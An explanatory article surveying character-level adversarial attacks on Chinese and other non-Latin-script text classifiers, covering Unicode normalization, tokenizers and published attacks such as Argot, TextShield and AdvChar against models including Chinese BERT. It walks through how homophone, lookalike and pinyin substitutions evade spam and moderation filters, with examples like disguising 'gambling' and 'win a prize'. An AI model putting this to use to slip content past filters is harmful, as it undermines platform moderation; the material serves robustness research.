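# Character-level adversarial attacks on Chinese and other non-Latin-script text

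## Four kinds of script and how a text classifier reads them

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Online platforms run classifiers on far more text than their staff could read. People who want to get a text past a classifier often respell it by hand. A reader understands "fr33 m0ney" at once, but a program that searches for "free money" misses it. Researchers call such writing obfuscated text. They have also written algorithms for character-level adversarial attacks, which search for the few character changes most likely to make a classifier err.

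The best-known early results are for English. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) reported a 100 per cent success rate against Amazon's commercial service for judging the sentiment of film reviews, while human readers correctly recognised 94.9 per cent of the altered texts in the study. The companies whose services they attacked said they would fix the weaknesses, so the success rate applies to the products of that time. English also has a simple script, with 26 letters written in a row and spaces between words. Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Tibetan are written in other ways, so an attacker has other things to change.

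### One word in four scripts

Linguists classify writing systems by the unit of language that a written sign most directly represents. In *Writing Systems*, Comrie distinguishes five basic types: alphabetic, consonantal, alphasyllabic, syllabic and logographic. An alphabetic sign stands for a single speech sound, and a logographic sign stands for a word or a meaningful part of one.

The Chinese word for "sugar" is 糖, one character for one syllable. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters, spells it *táng*, where the accent marks the tone. Many characters combine a component that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the sound. In 糖, the left side, 米, means "rice", and the right side, 唐, is itself a character pronounced *táng*. The character 塘, "pond", has the same right side and the same pronunciation, so it resembles 糖 in both shape and sound. The Unicode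 Consortium, which maintains the international standard for encoding text, puts the number of Chinese characters in the tens of thousands, with nearly 10,000 in everyday use across East Asia. Chinese text has no spaces between words.

The Korean word for sugar is 설탕, *seoltang*. Its two square blocks look a little like Chinese characters, but each one spells out a syllable in letters called jamo: ㅅ (*s*), ㅓ (*eo*) and ㄹ (*l*) in the left block, ㅌ (*t*), ㅏ (*a*) and ㅇ (*ng*) in the right. Modern Korean allows 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 27 final consonants or none, which makes 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 possible blocks. The Unicode standard has the same number of ready-made syllables, according to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Korean*.

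The Arabic word for sugar is سكر, *sukkar*, written from right to left with the letters for *s*, *k* and *r*. Ordinary Arabic text omits the short vowels and the doubling of the *k*. Writers who want to be explicit, as in a schoolbook, add diacritics, so سُكَّر has one mark each for the *u*, the doubled consonant and the *a*. Readers normally infer these from context, which they need because the same three letters also spell *sukr*, "drunkenness".

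A Hindi word for sugar, चीनी (*cīnī*), is written in the Devanagari script. Each consonant letter carries a built-in vowel, so च alone is *ca* and न alone is *na*. A vowel sign (in Hindi, matra) attached to the consonant replaces that vowel, and here the sign ी makes the syllables *cī* and *nī*. When two consonants meet with no vowel between them, a sign called the virama cancels the first consonant's vowel, and the two letters usually merge into a conjunct. Another Hindi word for sugar, शक्कर (*śakkar*), contains the conjunct क्क, which a computer stores as *ka*, virama, *ka*. A good font may hold hundreds of conjunct shapes, but Unicode gives none of them its own code. Tibetan script descends from the same ancient Indian script as Devanagari and shares much of its structure.

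### Code points and normalization

Computers store text as numbers, and fonts supply the shapes. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, called its code point, from a range of 1,114,112. People write a code point as "U+" followed by the number in base 16, so 糖 is U+7CD6. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, what a reader perceives as one character may take several code points. Most systems store code points as bytes using UTF-8, which takes one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for an Arabic letter, three for a Devanagari sign, a Korean block or a common Chinese character, and four for the rarest Chinese characters.

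| Word for sugar | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| English: sugar | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese: 糖 | 1 | 3 |
| Korean: 설탕 | 2 | 6 |
| Arabic without diacritics: سكر | 3 | 6 |
| Arabic with diacritics: سُكَّر | 6 | 12 |
| Hindi: चीनी | 4 | 12 |

Two strings can look the same on a screen but be stored differently. Latin *o*, Cyrillic *o* and Greek omicron are indistinguishable in most fonts, but Unicode gives them separate code points because they belong to different scripts. Unicode also allows more than one encoding of the same text. The letter Ç may be a single code point or a C followed by a separate cedilla, and a Korean block may be one code point or a sequence of jamo. A filter that compares raw code points will miss a listed word in its other encoding.

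Unicode normalization handles characters that have several encodings. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes the steps for one form, NFC. A program splits every composite character into its parts, puts any accents and other attached marks into a fixed order, and then rejoins the parts wherever the standard has a composite for them. A *q* with a dot above and a dot below therefore ends up as the same sequence whichever dot the writer typed first.

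NFKC does all of this and also replaces stylistic variants with their plain equivalents. It turns the wide Latin letters common in East Asian typesetting (ＦＲＥＥ) into FREE, a circled digit into a plain digit, and the single character ﬁ into *f* and *i*. NFC leaves all three unchanged. An advertiser who types in wide letters gets past a word filter that applies NFC, but not one that applies NFKC.

The Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because the extra changes it makes can alter meaning. For example, it turns 10⁵ into 105. Joining two normalized strings can also produce one that is not normalized, because a mark at the start of the second may belong with the letter at the end of the first. A moderation system that normalizes a title and a message separately and then joins them has to check the text around the join.

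Neither form changes a Cyrillic *o* in an English word, or 塘 in place of 糖. Under the standard, these are different characters, and undoing such a swap also requires knowing which characters look or sound alike.

### From a sentence to a prediction

The Chinese review 这糖很难吃 means "this candy tastes bad". Its characters individually mean "this, candy, very, hard, eat". An attacker can replace 难 ("hard") with 南 ("south"), which is also pronounced *nán*. A Chinese reader who sounds out 这糖很南吃 can still easily understand the complaint.

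A modern classifier processes the two versions in four steps. First, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model works on. Suppose each character is one token. The tokenizer looks up each token in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and outputs its position there. With invented numbers, the clean sentence might become 12, 871, 40, 305, 96 and the altered one 12, 871, 40, 412, 96. The numbers only identify tokens, so tokens 305 and 306 need have nothing in common.

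Next, the model uses each number to look up a row in a table. The row, called an embedding, is a list of several hundred values. The models in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) use 768. The rows start out random, and training gradually makes them similar for tokens that appear in similar contexts. The row for 南 therefore reflects compass directions and place names, and the row for 难 reflects difficulty. The rows barely reflect that the two characters sound the same, because ordinary training text contains no pronunciations.

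The model's layers then combine the rows, so that the value for each position also depends on its neighbours. The model then produces one score per class, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class *k* is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes *j*, where z_k is the score for class *k*. If the clean review scores 2.0 for "negative" and −1.0 for "positive", the probability of "negative" is about 95 per cent. If the swap changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.6, that probability drops to about 40 per cent and the label changes to "positive".

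Whether one swap is enough depends on the text and the model. A longer review contains other complaints, and training data with many typing errors may already include 南 used this way. An attacker usually has to search for a character whose replacement changes the model's output.

### Character, subword and byte tokenizers

The tokenizer determines how much disruption a changed character causes, and the three common designs handle rare or unseen characters differently.

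Many Chinese models use a character tokenizer, which gives each character in its vocabulary its own token. Si and colleagues gave each tokenizer they compared a vocabulary of 22,675 entries, which is fewer than the number of Chinese characters in existence. Every character outside the vocabulary becomes the same "unknown" token, so the model cannot tell these characters apart. A rare character inside the vocabulary has its own embedding, but training has seldom adjusted it, so its values may be close to random. An attacker can exploit either situation by replacing a telling character with an obscure one that a reader can still work out.

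Older English classifiers had the same weakness at the level of whole words. They kept a dictionary of known words, and Li and colleagues' attack exploits how few of the possible strings it covers. Five letters allow 26⁵, or almost 11.9 million, combinations, so nearly any misspelling of "awful" falls outside the dictionary and the classifier treats it as "unknown".

Subword tokenizers were the answer to this problem in English. Their vocabulary is built from strings that occur often in a large body of text, so a common word gets one token and a rare word is split into pieces, down to single letters if necessary. "Terrible" may be one token and "terrib1e" four. The split keeps every character, but each of the four pieces has its own row in the embedding table, and the model has to have learned that in this order they mean "terrible". In Chinese, the frequent strings are often words. If 难吃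 ("bad-tasting") is a single token, changing it to 南吃 replaces that token with two unrelated characters. If a character is missing from the vocabulary, some subword tokenizers output "unknown", while others fall back on its bytes.

Character and subword tokenizers perform about equally well on clean text. Si and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 70.75 per cent with a character tokenizer and 70.83 per cent with a subword tokenizer across ten Chinese language tasks, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Testing only on clean text does not show a developer how either will behave on altered text.

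A byte tokenizer reads UTF-8 directly. Only 256 byte values are possible, so no character can be unknown. A character that never occurred in training reaches the model as known bytes in a new order. Bytes are of limited help in matching characters that sound or look alike. The code points of Chinese characters do not follow pronunciation, so the homophones 难 (E9 9A BE in base 16) and 南 (E5 8D 97) share no bytes. Sequences also grow longer, and the five-character review becomes fifteen tokens.

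So in all three designs, a homophone is no more closely related to the original character than any other character is, unless the designers add pronunciation. Si and colleagues did this with a tokenizer that spells out each character by sound before splitting the result into tokens.

### Edits and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model makes a mistake but a human reader still understands it the same way. Given a classifier F and a text x with true label y, Li and colleagues define the attacker's goal as finding a text x′ such that F(x′) ≠ y and S(x, x′) ≥ ε, where S measures similarity and ε is a threshold. S stands in for the human reader's judgment, but it can rate two texts as similar when a person finds one of them garbled, so studies of these attacks also need human readers.

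Attacks on English text use a few kinds of letter edit. The examples here come from *TEXTBUGGER*, by Li and colleagues. An insertion adds a character to a word, often a space ("f oolish"), so a program that splits text at spaces breaks the word in two. A deletion removes a letter, usually from the middle ("folish"). A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh"), as in a common typing error. A lookalike replacement substitutes a similar-looking character for a letter ("fo0lish", with a zero). Each edit relies on readers recognising a word from most of its letters, and *TEXTBUGGER* leaves the first and last letters in place when it deletes or swaps.

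An attacker's method for choosing among these edits depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. For the word at position *i*, Li and colleagues calculate ∂F_y/∂x_i, the rate at which the model's confidence in the correct label changes with that word's representation. They sort the words by this value, try several edits on the top one, keep the edit that lowers the confidence most, and move down the list until the predicted label changes or the text differs too much from the original.

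In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, such as a label or a confidence score. Li and colleagues feed the classifier one sentence at a time to find those that most influence its prediction, then estimate each word's importance by deleting it and measuring how far the confidence falls. Every trial uses a query, and commercial services limit free queries, so an efficient search matters as much as an effective edit. An attacker can also prepare texts against their own model and send them to a different one. In the same study, texts prepared this way fooled several commercial services.

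White-box access is the harsher test because it comes closer to a model's worst case, but black-box access is closer to what a spammer has when targeting a platform.

Suppose a platform adds a corrector that changes 南吃 back to 难吃. The corrector may look excellent if researchers test it on altered texts produced against the old, undefended classifier. In an adaptive attack, they rerun the search for substitutes on the defended system, corrector included, so the search rejects 南 and tries other characters. Testing a defence only on old examples shows whether it stops those examples, but not how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it.

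### Measuring an attack

Nearly every study reports a perturbation rate, the share of characters or words in a text that the attack changed. The rate depends heavily on which unit a paper uses. In 这糖很南吃, the attack has replaced 难 with 南, which changes one character of five (20 per cent) and one word of four (25 per cent, counting 这, 糖, 很 and 难吃). A one-letter misspelling in the English sentence "This candy tastes awful" also changes one word of four, but only one letter of twenty (5 per cent). A limit on the character rate that permits a few typing errors in English can rule out even a single substitution in a short Chinese text.

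The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the model is made to err. Papers disagree about the denominator, because a classifier also gets some texts wrong before anyone attacks it. Imagine two classifiers that each face the same 100 reviews, and an attack that leaves their existing mistakes alone:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 80 | 60 |
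| Correct before, wrong after | 40 | 27 |
| Newly wrong, as a share of those correct before | 50% | 45% |
| Newly wrong, as a share of all 100 | 40% | 27% |
| All errors after the attack, as a share of all 100 | 60% | 67% |

An author could correctly report 40, 50 or 60 per cent for classifier A, depending on the measure. The measure also changes how A and B rank. Counting only new errors makes B look more robust than A, but B ends up with more wrong answers because it was less accurate to begin with.

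The success rate is usually calculated as a share of the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, which separates the attack's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes. Accuracy under attack then equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate), which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent for A and 0.6 × 0.55 = 33 per cent for B. Without the clean accuracy, a reader can't make this conversion, and success rates from two papers may not be comparable. Success rates also depend on the perturbation rate, since an attacker who may change half the characters in a text will succeed more often than one who may change a tenth, but may make the text unreadable.

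## How an attack on a Chinese classifier is carried out

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a Chinese review can use the same general method as in English, finding the words the classifier relies on most, changing them and checking the result. The edits need more thought, because most Chinese words have only two to four characters and each character carries meaning, whereas an English word is usually still recognizable with a letter missing. Deleting the first character of 不好 ("bad", literally "not good") leaves 好, "good". *Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain why it drops deletion when adapting the English attacks to Chinese. Its program, also called Argot, keeps two of the English edits in adapted form and adds three that depend on Chinese writing.

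Argot is a black-box attack that relies on the classifier's confidence score for every label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

### Argot's search, step by step

In this example, where all scores are invented, a classifier labels the hotel review 房间太吵，早餐难吃 ("the room is too noisy, the breakfast tastes bad") as negative with a confidence of 0.94.

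Argot first runs the word segmentation program jieba, which would divide the review into 房间 (room), 太 (too), 吵 (noisy), 早餐 (breakfast) and 难吃 (bad-tasting). It then deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier with the remaining text. The confidence falls to 0.61 without 难吃 and to 0.70 without 吵, while deleting any other word changes it by at most 0.02. Argot ranks the words by these drops and changes only the important ones, so that the text stays readable. Suppose it selects 难吃 and 吵.

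For each listed word, Argot tries five kinds of change:

| Change | 难吃 becomes | Confidence in "negative" | 吵 becomes | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the word with a synonym from a dictionary | 不好吃 | 0.93 | 嘈杂 | 0.94 |
| Shuffle the characters within the word | 吃难 | 0.82 | (only one character) | |
| Split a character into its components | 又隹吃 | 0.74 | 口少 | 0.78 |
| Substitute a character that looks similar | 滩吃 | 0.69 | 抄 | 0.75 |
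| Substitute a character that sounds the same or nearly the same | 南吃 | 0.66 | 炒 | 0.72 |

The synonym and shuffle edits come from English attacks, and the other three are new. Argot finds similar-looking characters with a small neural network that compares pictures of them.

None of the nine altered reviews brings the confidence below 0.5, so the label is still "negative". The version with 南吃 lowers the confidence most, by 0.94 − 0.66 = 0.28, so Argot uses it as the starting text for a second round. Suppose the second round targets 吵, because 难吃 has already changed. Replacing 吵 with 炒 ("stir-fry", also pronounced *chǎo*) lowers the confidence to 0.41. The label changes to "positive", and Argot stops and outputs 房间太炒，早餐南吃. A Chinese reader who sounds this out will still understand both complaints.

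The attack has changed two characters out of eight and used 19 queries: one for the original review, five to rank the words, nine in the first round and four in the second. A targeted attack runs the same loop but keeps the version that most raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen label.

The program chooses edits in this loop using only the classifier's scores. If the lookalike step had replaced 吵 with 妙, which differs only in its left side, the review would begin "the room is too wonderful". The label might well flip, and the program would report a success, but a human reader would be misled too. Argot relies on its edits being mild enough that this seldom happens.

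### Argot's results

For the untargeted attack, Zhang and colleagues collected 31,659 Chinese reviews of hotels, books and electronic products and trained classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They built character-based and word-based versions of two kinds of neural network: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects informative patterns in short runs of neighbouring words or characters, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of it. All four classifiers were 89 or 90 per cent accurate before the attack.

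Argot's success rate ranged from 93.73 per cent against the character-based CNN to 99.73 per cent against the character-based LSTM. On average it changed 9 to 14 per cent of the characters, or roughly 7 to 11 characters in a review of average length (about 80 characters). At the reported speeds, an attack on a review of that length took 17 to 46 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues describe the success rate as the number of validation texts that the attack turned into ones that fool the model. They do not say how they treated texts that the model already got wrong. They must have either left these out or counted them as successes, because a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time cannot be newly wrong on 99.73 per cent of all texts. Either way, accuracy under attack is about 6 per cent for the character-based CNN and below 1 per cent for the character-based LSTM.

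The CNN and LSTM designs that Argot targets date from 2014 and 2015, before Google researchers released the language model BERT in 2018. Developers pretrain BERT on a large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on a specific task. Argot's percentages therefore describe an older generation of classifiers and can't be used as estimates for a current one.

For the targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues used news articles of about 1,000 characters in five categories. Most category changes succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, but some were much harder. Making the character-based CNN label education news as sports worked for 84 per cent of articles and required changing 37 per cent of the characters, or about 370 in an average article. A reader would be unlikely to see such a text as only slightly altered.

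Zhang and colleagues showed 50 randomly chosen texts from Argot to 25 native speakers aged around 24. They report that 84 per cent of the volunteers found the texts readable and 91 per cent gave them the same label as the originals. The average score for how well the meaning had survived was 4.6 out of 5. The volunteers saw each altered text next to its original, so the study probably overstates how readable the texts are on their own. Someone who has just read "the breakfast tastes bad" will easily understand 早餐南吃, but a user scrolling through reviews sees only the altered version.

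*Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, adds a white-box attack that ranks words by gradient instead of deleting them one at a time. The attack calculates the rate at which the confidence changes with each value in a word's embedding, then scores the word by the square root of the sum of the squared rates. A small change to the embedding of a high-scoring word can have a large effect on the confidence.

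White-box access helped most against the character-based CNN, where success rose from 93.73 to 99.73 per cent. Success rates against the other three targets were already near 100 per cent, so there was little room for improvement. The difference was under half a percentage point for each, and the white-box attack did slightly worse against two of them. Liu and colleagues also report that Argot's texts got past a Chinese security company's commercial content filter and that the attack performed well against pretrained models.

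### The edits that people use by hand

Argot's five changes came from an analysis of how Chinese differs from English, whereas Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, modelled six edits on tricks that users of Chinese platforms were already using. They needed many altered texts to test a defence for Chinese content filters, and collecting them by hand was slow. They therefore adapted the English attack TEXTBUGGER, keeping its method of ranking words and replacing its letter edits with their six. The table applies each edit to 赌博 (*dǔbó*, "gambling"). The lookalike example comes from their paper, and the others follow its descriptions.

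| Edit | What changes | 赌博 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | A meaningless character goes inside the word | 赌&博 |
| PyConvert | Pinyin replaces the characters, sometimes with a further misspelling | du bo |
| Split | The components of a character become separate characters | 贝者博 |
| Sim2Trad | A traditional character replaces its simplified form | 賭博 |
| GlyphSim | Similar-looking characters replace the originals | 堵搏 |
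| PhoneticSim | A character with the same pronunciation replaces the original | 赌伯 |

Sim2Trad works because the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional forms used in Taiwan and Hong Kong have separate code points. Most readers recognise both 赌 and 賭, but a character tokenizer maps them to different tokens.

Li, Du and colleagues compared these edits with a sample of real obfuscated texts and found that more than 98 per cent fitted one of the six types. They had collected 4,000 such texts from social media for the whole study, half of them abusive and half pornographic. The figure may not hold for spam, because advertisers may use other tricks, such as disguising a phone number or web address. The six types were also modelled on known tricks, and the sample may include too few unfamiliar ones because they are harder to spot when collecting texts.

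Insert and PyConvert were the most common edits in the real texts, and Sim2Trad was less common than the others. Li, Du and colleagues suggest that Insert and PyConvert are easy to type, while platforms can undo Sim2Trad by converting all text to simplified characters before classification. People choose edits that take little effort and that their readers will understand, whereas the automated attack selects edits by their effect on the classifier's score. It used Insert less than the other edits because a stray symbol lowered the classifier's confidence less, and the model the researchers examined most closely was most sensitive to PyConvert.

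Against undefended CNN and LSTM classifiers, the adapted attack succeeded on 84 to 89 per cent of texts. The researchers used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the figure excludes mistakes the classifier already made. They allowed at most four changes per text, and the texts averaged about 40 characters. A successful attack changed about two words and took 61 to 66 queries. They also attacked the 2020 versions of four commercial moderation services, run by Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and NetEase, and succeeded on 81 to 94 per cent of texts. The companies had said that these services could handle lookalike and sound-alike spellings.

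*Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2024) summarises two other black-box attacks that use a smaller set of edits. WordHandling (2019) ranks words with a new formula and replaces the top ones with homophones. CWordAttacker (2020) ranks words by deleting them, as Argot does, and rewrites them in traditional characters or pinyin. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification*, object that attacks with traditional characters and homophones alter too much of the text and produce poor examples. They limit their own attack to characters with more than one pronunciation.

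### Searching with the gradients of Chinese BERT

With access to a model's parameters, an attacker can use gradients to find the replacement characters as well as the words to attack. HotFlip (2018), a method for English text, uses gradients to choose which letter to change and what to change it to. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, argue that this requires too much computation in Chinese. An English text of 20 letters allows 20 × 25 = 500 single changes. With 5,000 common characters to choose from, a Chinese headline of 20 characters allows almost 100,000. Two changes at once allow about 119,000 combinations in English and 4.7 billion in Chinese. Checking even a small share of these with a model as large as BERT takes a lot of computation.

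AdvChar searches for replacement characters by adjusting embeddings, which can change by tiny amounts, instead of going through the characters one by one. It adds a small shift, starting from zero, to the embedding at each position and finds the character whose embedding is nearest to the result. A character is replaced only when the shift is large enough that another character is nearer. AdvChar then runs the resulting text through the classifier, adjusts the shifts and repeats the process up to 100 times. BERT's parameters stay fixed.

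The adjustments aim to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The vector e* contains all the shifts, ‖e*‖ is their overall size, and x′ is the altered text. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the model relative to keeping the shifts small. For an untargeted attack, g is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, with a floor at −κ. With κ set to 5, g is 2.0 if the correct class scores 3.0 and the runner-up 1.0, and −2.8 if a wrong class leads by 2.8. The attack can still lower g by widening that lead to 5, so a larger κ requires a more confident mistake. The first term keeps most characters unchanged, since every shift adds to the total.

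Wang and colleagues tested AdvChar on Chinese BERT, using news headlines in 14 categories and descriptions of finance accounts on the messaging service WeChat in 11 categories. Accuracy fell from 91.8 per cent to zero on the headlines, with an average of 1.58 characters changed, and from 88.6 per cent to zero on the WeChat descriptions, with an average of 2.57. Replacing two or three characters at random succeeded for only 4 per cent of headlines and 0.6 per cent of descriptions. Most random errors of this size therefore do not make BERT misclassify a text, and the drop in accuracy comes from AdvChar's search for effective changes.

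In one example, AdvChar changed 宝 ("treasure") to 气 ("gas") in the name of the investment platform 网富宝 (*Wangfubao*), which opens the platform's description. This changed the account's label from "funds" to "other financial management". Wang and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate 气 with accounts that deal in oil and gas products. They conclude that such classifiers rely on a few indicative characters rather than on the whole sentence.

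The two characters neither look nor sound alike. AdvChar measures closeness between embeddings, so it does not favour swaps that a reader could undo by sound or shape. In this example, the correct name appears again a few words later, which helps the reader, but other texts may offer fewer clues. According to *Expanding Scope* (2023), attacks of this kind tend to put characters where they do not fit the context, which makes the text less fluent.

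Wang and colleagues showed ten native Chinese students 50 clean and 50 altered WeChat descriptions and asked them to choose between two labels for each. The students picked the correct label for 84 per cent of the clean texts and 80 per cent of the altered ones, a gap smaller than the spread in the results. BERT's accuracy on the same comparison fell from 82 per cent to zero. The altered texts remained understandable enough for people to sort. But guessing alone would score 50 per cent, and someone can recognise a text as being about funds without noticing that a company's name has changed, so the test gives little evidence about whether every detail survived.

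Wang and colleagues also tried their texts on a second BERT classifier with different parameters, as an attacker without white-box access would have to. Targeted attacks on the WeChat data lowered accuracy the most, from 88.2 to 14.3 per cent. In the other three combinations of data and attack type, accuracy was between 49 and 57 per cent. The targeted WeChat texts had at least six changed characters on average, more than twice as many as the most lightly altered untargeted ones, which may explain part of the difference. Both classifiers were versions of BERT, so the experiment does not show how well the texts would transfer to a different kind of model.

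### Replacing whole words and phrases

Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) responded to the complaint about fluency by changing the unit of replacement. In *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, they built a vocabulary of 60,000 "pieces", strings that a program extracted from a large collection of Chinese text without first segmenting it into words. About 9 per cent of the pieces are single characters, most are words of two or three characters, and some are phrases such as 这个问题 ("this problem").

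A model with BERT's architecture, trained to predict hidden pieces from the surrounding text, supplies replacements. For 今天 ("today") it may suggest the synonym 今日, the longer 今天的 ("today's") or the single character 今. The attack hides each piece in turn and ranks the pieces by how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then works down the ranking, trying 12 suggestions for each piece and keeping the most damaging one, until the label changes.

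Li, Shao and colleagues attacked fine-tuned Chinese BERT classifiers with 200 texts from each of four datasets. On a dataset of posts from the social network Weibo, sorted by emotion, accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 35 per cent when the attack replaced pieces and to 27 per cent when it replaced single characters. Of the texts that were initially classified correctly, about 62 per cent changed label when pieces were replaced and about 71 per cent when characters were. On the other three datasets, replacing characters lowered accuracy by 2 to 3.5 percentage points more than replacing pieces did.

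Human judges rated the fluency of the texts with replaced pieces at 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5, which was 0.2 to 0.4 points above the texts with replaced characters. They also agreed slightly more often that the original label still applied to the texts with replaced pieces. Li, Shao and colleagues argue that the quality of the texts matters more than the success rate, because an attack can always raise its success rate by trying more candidates.

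Fluent replacements have a different weakness, since they can change a sentence's meaning without the reader noticing. A misspelling such as 南吃 looks wrong, so the reader knows to look for the intended word. In one published example, from a court judgment, 打伤 ("injured") becomes 重伤 ("seriously injured"), and the classifier changes the case's category from intentional injury to drunk driving. A human evaluator would still choose the original category and find the sentence fluent, but would misunderstand what had happened.

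## Replacing Chinese characters by others that sound alike

Homophone substitutions, such as 南吃 for 难吃 ("bad-tasting"), rely on readers immediately noticing and correcting the error. Mandarin suits them because it has few syllables for its thousands of characters, so nearly every character has substitutes. Chinese readers also see such errors every day because people often type characters by their pronunciation.

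### Few syllables, thousands of characters

A Mandarin syllable has up to three parts: an initial consonant, a final (the vowel and whatever follows it) and a tone. In *táng*, "sugar", the initial is *t*, the final is *ang* and the accent marks the second of four main tones. Few combinations of initial and final occur. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) found 12,166 different characters in 11.7 million Weibo posts. Ignoring tone, these characters share 419 syllables, an average of 29 characters per syllable. Even if every syllable occurred in all four tones, there would be only 1,676 sounds, with about seven characters for each.

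Readers get practice with sound-alike substitutions from the pinyin keyboard, the usual way of typing Chinese. The user types *yinhang*, and a program called an input method editor lists words with that spelling, such as 银行 (*yínháng*, "bank") and 引航 (*yǐnháng*, "to pilot a ship"). A user in a hurry may pick the wrong one. *READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 240 sentences from fast typists. In 56 per cent of the errors the typist had entered the right pinyin but chosen the wrong word, and in the other 44 per cent the pinyin was wrong. In 31 per cent of cases the typists entered only the first letter of each syllable. One of them typed *yjl* for 要尽力 (*yào jìnlì*, "must do one's best"), and the keyboard produced 药剂量 (*yào jìliàng*, "dose of medicine").

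Some misspellings are widely understood jokes. Weibo users write 河蟹 (*héxiè*, "river crab") for 和谐 (*héxié*, "to harmonise"), which is slang for censorship. The two words are pronounced the same except for the tone of the second syllable.

### Building the list of substitutes

An attack program such as Argot needs a list of substitutes to try before it can query the classifier. A longer list offers more chances of success but requires more queries, and it contains more substitutes from which readers cannot recover the original text. The table applies five ways of building the list to 银行 ("bank"), a word that a scammer might want to disguise.

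| Source of substitutes | 银行 becomes | What a character tokenizer passes to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact homophones | 银航 | 银 as before, then the token for 航 ("to sail") |
| Near homophones | 银寒 | 银 as before, then the token for 寒 ("cold") |
| Full pinyin | yinhang | One or more Latin tokens, perhaps *yin* and *hang* |
| Initials only | yh | One or two Latin tokens that many other words share |
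| Another reading of the same character | 银形 | 银 as before, then the token for 形 ("shape") |

To find exact homophones of 行 in 银行, a program looks up the character's pinyin (*háng*) in a dictionary and lists every other character with the same syllable and tone, such as 航. With a subword tokenizer, replacing 行 with 航 also breaks up the single token that 银行 probably has, as a swap does for 难吃.

Near homophones differ slightly in sound. A program can produce them by ignoring tone or by swapping sounds that many speakers confuse, such as *an* and *ang*, *z* and *zh*, or *n* and *l*. Replacing *ang* with *an* turns *háng* into *hán*, which can be written 寒. Replacing *zh* with *z* turns 中奖 (*zhòngjiǎng*, "to win a prize"), a common phrase in spam, into 粽奖, whose first character (*zòng*) means "rice dumpling". Near homophones are harder for a defender to trace, because a program that groups characters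 by exact pinyin links 行 to 航 but not to 寒. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, describe near homophones as by far the more common choice among people who disguise text.

Matching syllables without their tones can reverse the meaning of a text. 买 (*mǎi*) means "buy" and 卖 (*mài*) means "sell", so a program that ignores tone will include 别卖 ("don't sell it") among the possible replacements for 别买 ("don't buy it"). A reader may well believe the altered advice.

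Writing the word in pinyin removes the characters. A byte tokenizer receives seven bytes for *yinhang* and six for 银行, with none in common. Readers lose the tones but can usually supply them, as they do when typing. Initials are much more ambiguous. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SR for 生日 (*shēngrì*, "birthday"), but the same letters fit 收入 (*shōurù*, "income"). Similarly, *yh* in an advertisement from a bank could plausibly stand for 银行, 用户 (*yònghù*, "user") or 优惠 (*yōuhuì*, "discount").

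Yang and colleagues asked four native speakers to rate how readable altered sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. Full pinyin scored 4.4, homophones 4.2 and initials 3.5. The researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3, which probably raised the averages.

Characters with several readings complicate the list. In the Weibo count, 3,365 of the 12,166 characters have more than one reading even when tones are ignored. 行 is *háng* in 银行 ("bank") but *xíng* in 旅行 (*lǚxíng*, "travel"), so a dictionary lookup that ignores the neighbouring character may suggest replacing the 行 in 银行 with 形, which is also *xíng*. A reader who sounds out 银形 gets *yínxíng*, which is closer to 银杏 (*yínxìng*, "ginkgo") than to 银行.

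PGAS (2022) is a black-box attack that replaces only characters with more than one reading. It appears to be the attack by Zhang, Wu and colleagues described in the previous section, and Cao and colleagues summarise it without giving results. Most characters have only one reading, so this restriction keeps the number of changes low. Whether a reader can undo a change depends on which reading the substitute follows. For example, 银航 keeps the sound of 银行 (yínháng, "bank"), whereas 银形 changes it to yínxíng.

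### Homophones for Weibo posts

Weibo blocked posts containing listed words, so users replaced those words with homophones. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues automated this substitution. Popular homophones soon go on the list too, so their program chooses substitutes partly at random.

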